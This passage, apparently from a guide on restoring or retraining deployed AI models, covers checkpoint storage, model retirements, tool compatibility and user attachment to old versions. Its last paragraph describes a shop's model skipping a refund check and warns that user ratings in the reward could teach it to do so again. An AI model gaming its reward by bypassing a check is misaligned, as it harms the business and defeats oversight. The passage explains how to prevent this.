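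For the shop, retraining is worth the extra hours. But the time spanned by four checkpoints varies a great deal. With Cursor's five-hour rounds, it is less than a day, so restoring loses very little. GPT-4o had only five major updates in roughly its first year, so going back four could lose most of a year's improvements. An operator in that position may have little choice but corrective training.

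### Keeping old versions usable

Restoring an earlier version of a model requires a saved checkpoint. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a year of weekly versions needs about 3 terabytes, which most companies can afford. Resuming training from an old checkpoint also requires the training software's saved state, which can be several times larger than the checkpoint.

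A company that rents its model depends on the provider. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, but neither retirement affected developers using its API. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued on newer models.

An old checkpoint may also not work properly with current tools. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a shared workspace for writing and coding, from ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 models, but left it available to paying users for a limited time through older models. Similarly, the shop's checkpoint 7 may fail to call a courier tool correctly if the tool was added last week. The shop should save the instructions, tool definitions and serving software with each checkpoint, and occasionally test an old version in the current system. Like a restored memory, an old checkpoint can bring back customer data that the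 shop has since removed, and it can also undo a security fix.

An operator can reverse an update more easily if the older version is still running alongside the new one, because a version that still handles real work is less likely to fail when the operator switches back to it. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6 but left the July versions running in Codex and its Work product.

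Users may object to losing a version even if it had faults. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. The model was retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). By then, OpenAI had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. This is a sensible approach because users can keep the tone they like without the old weights.

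It would not work for a fault that users enjoy at someone else's expense. Some of the shop's customers will miss the instant refunds, and their ratings will probably fall after the repair. The shop has to leave that drop out of the reward, or the next update may teach the model to skip the check again.
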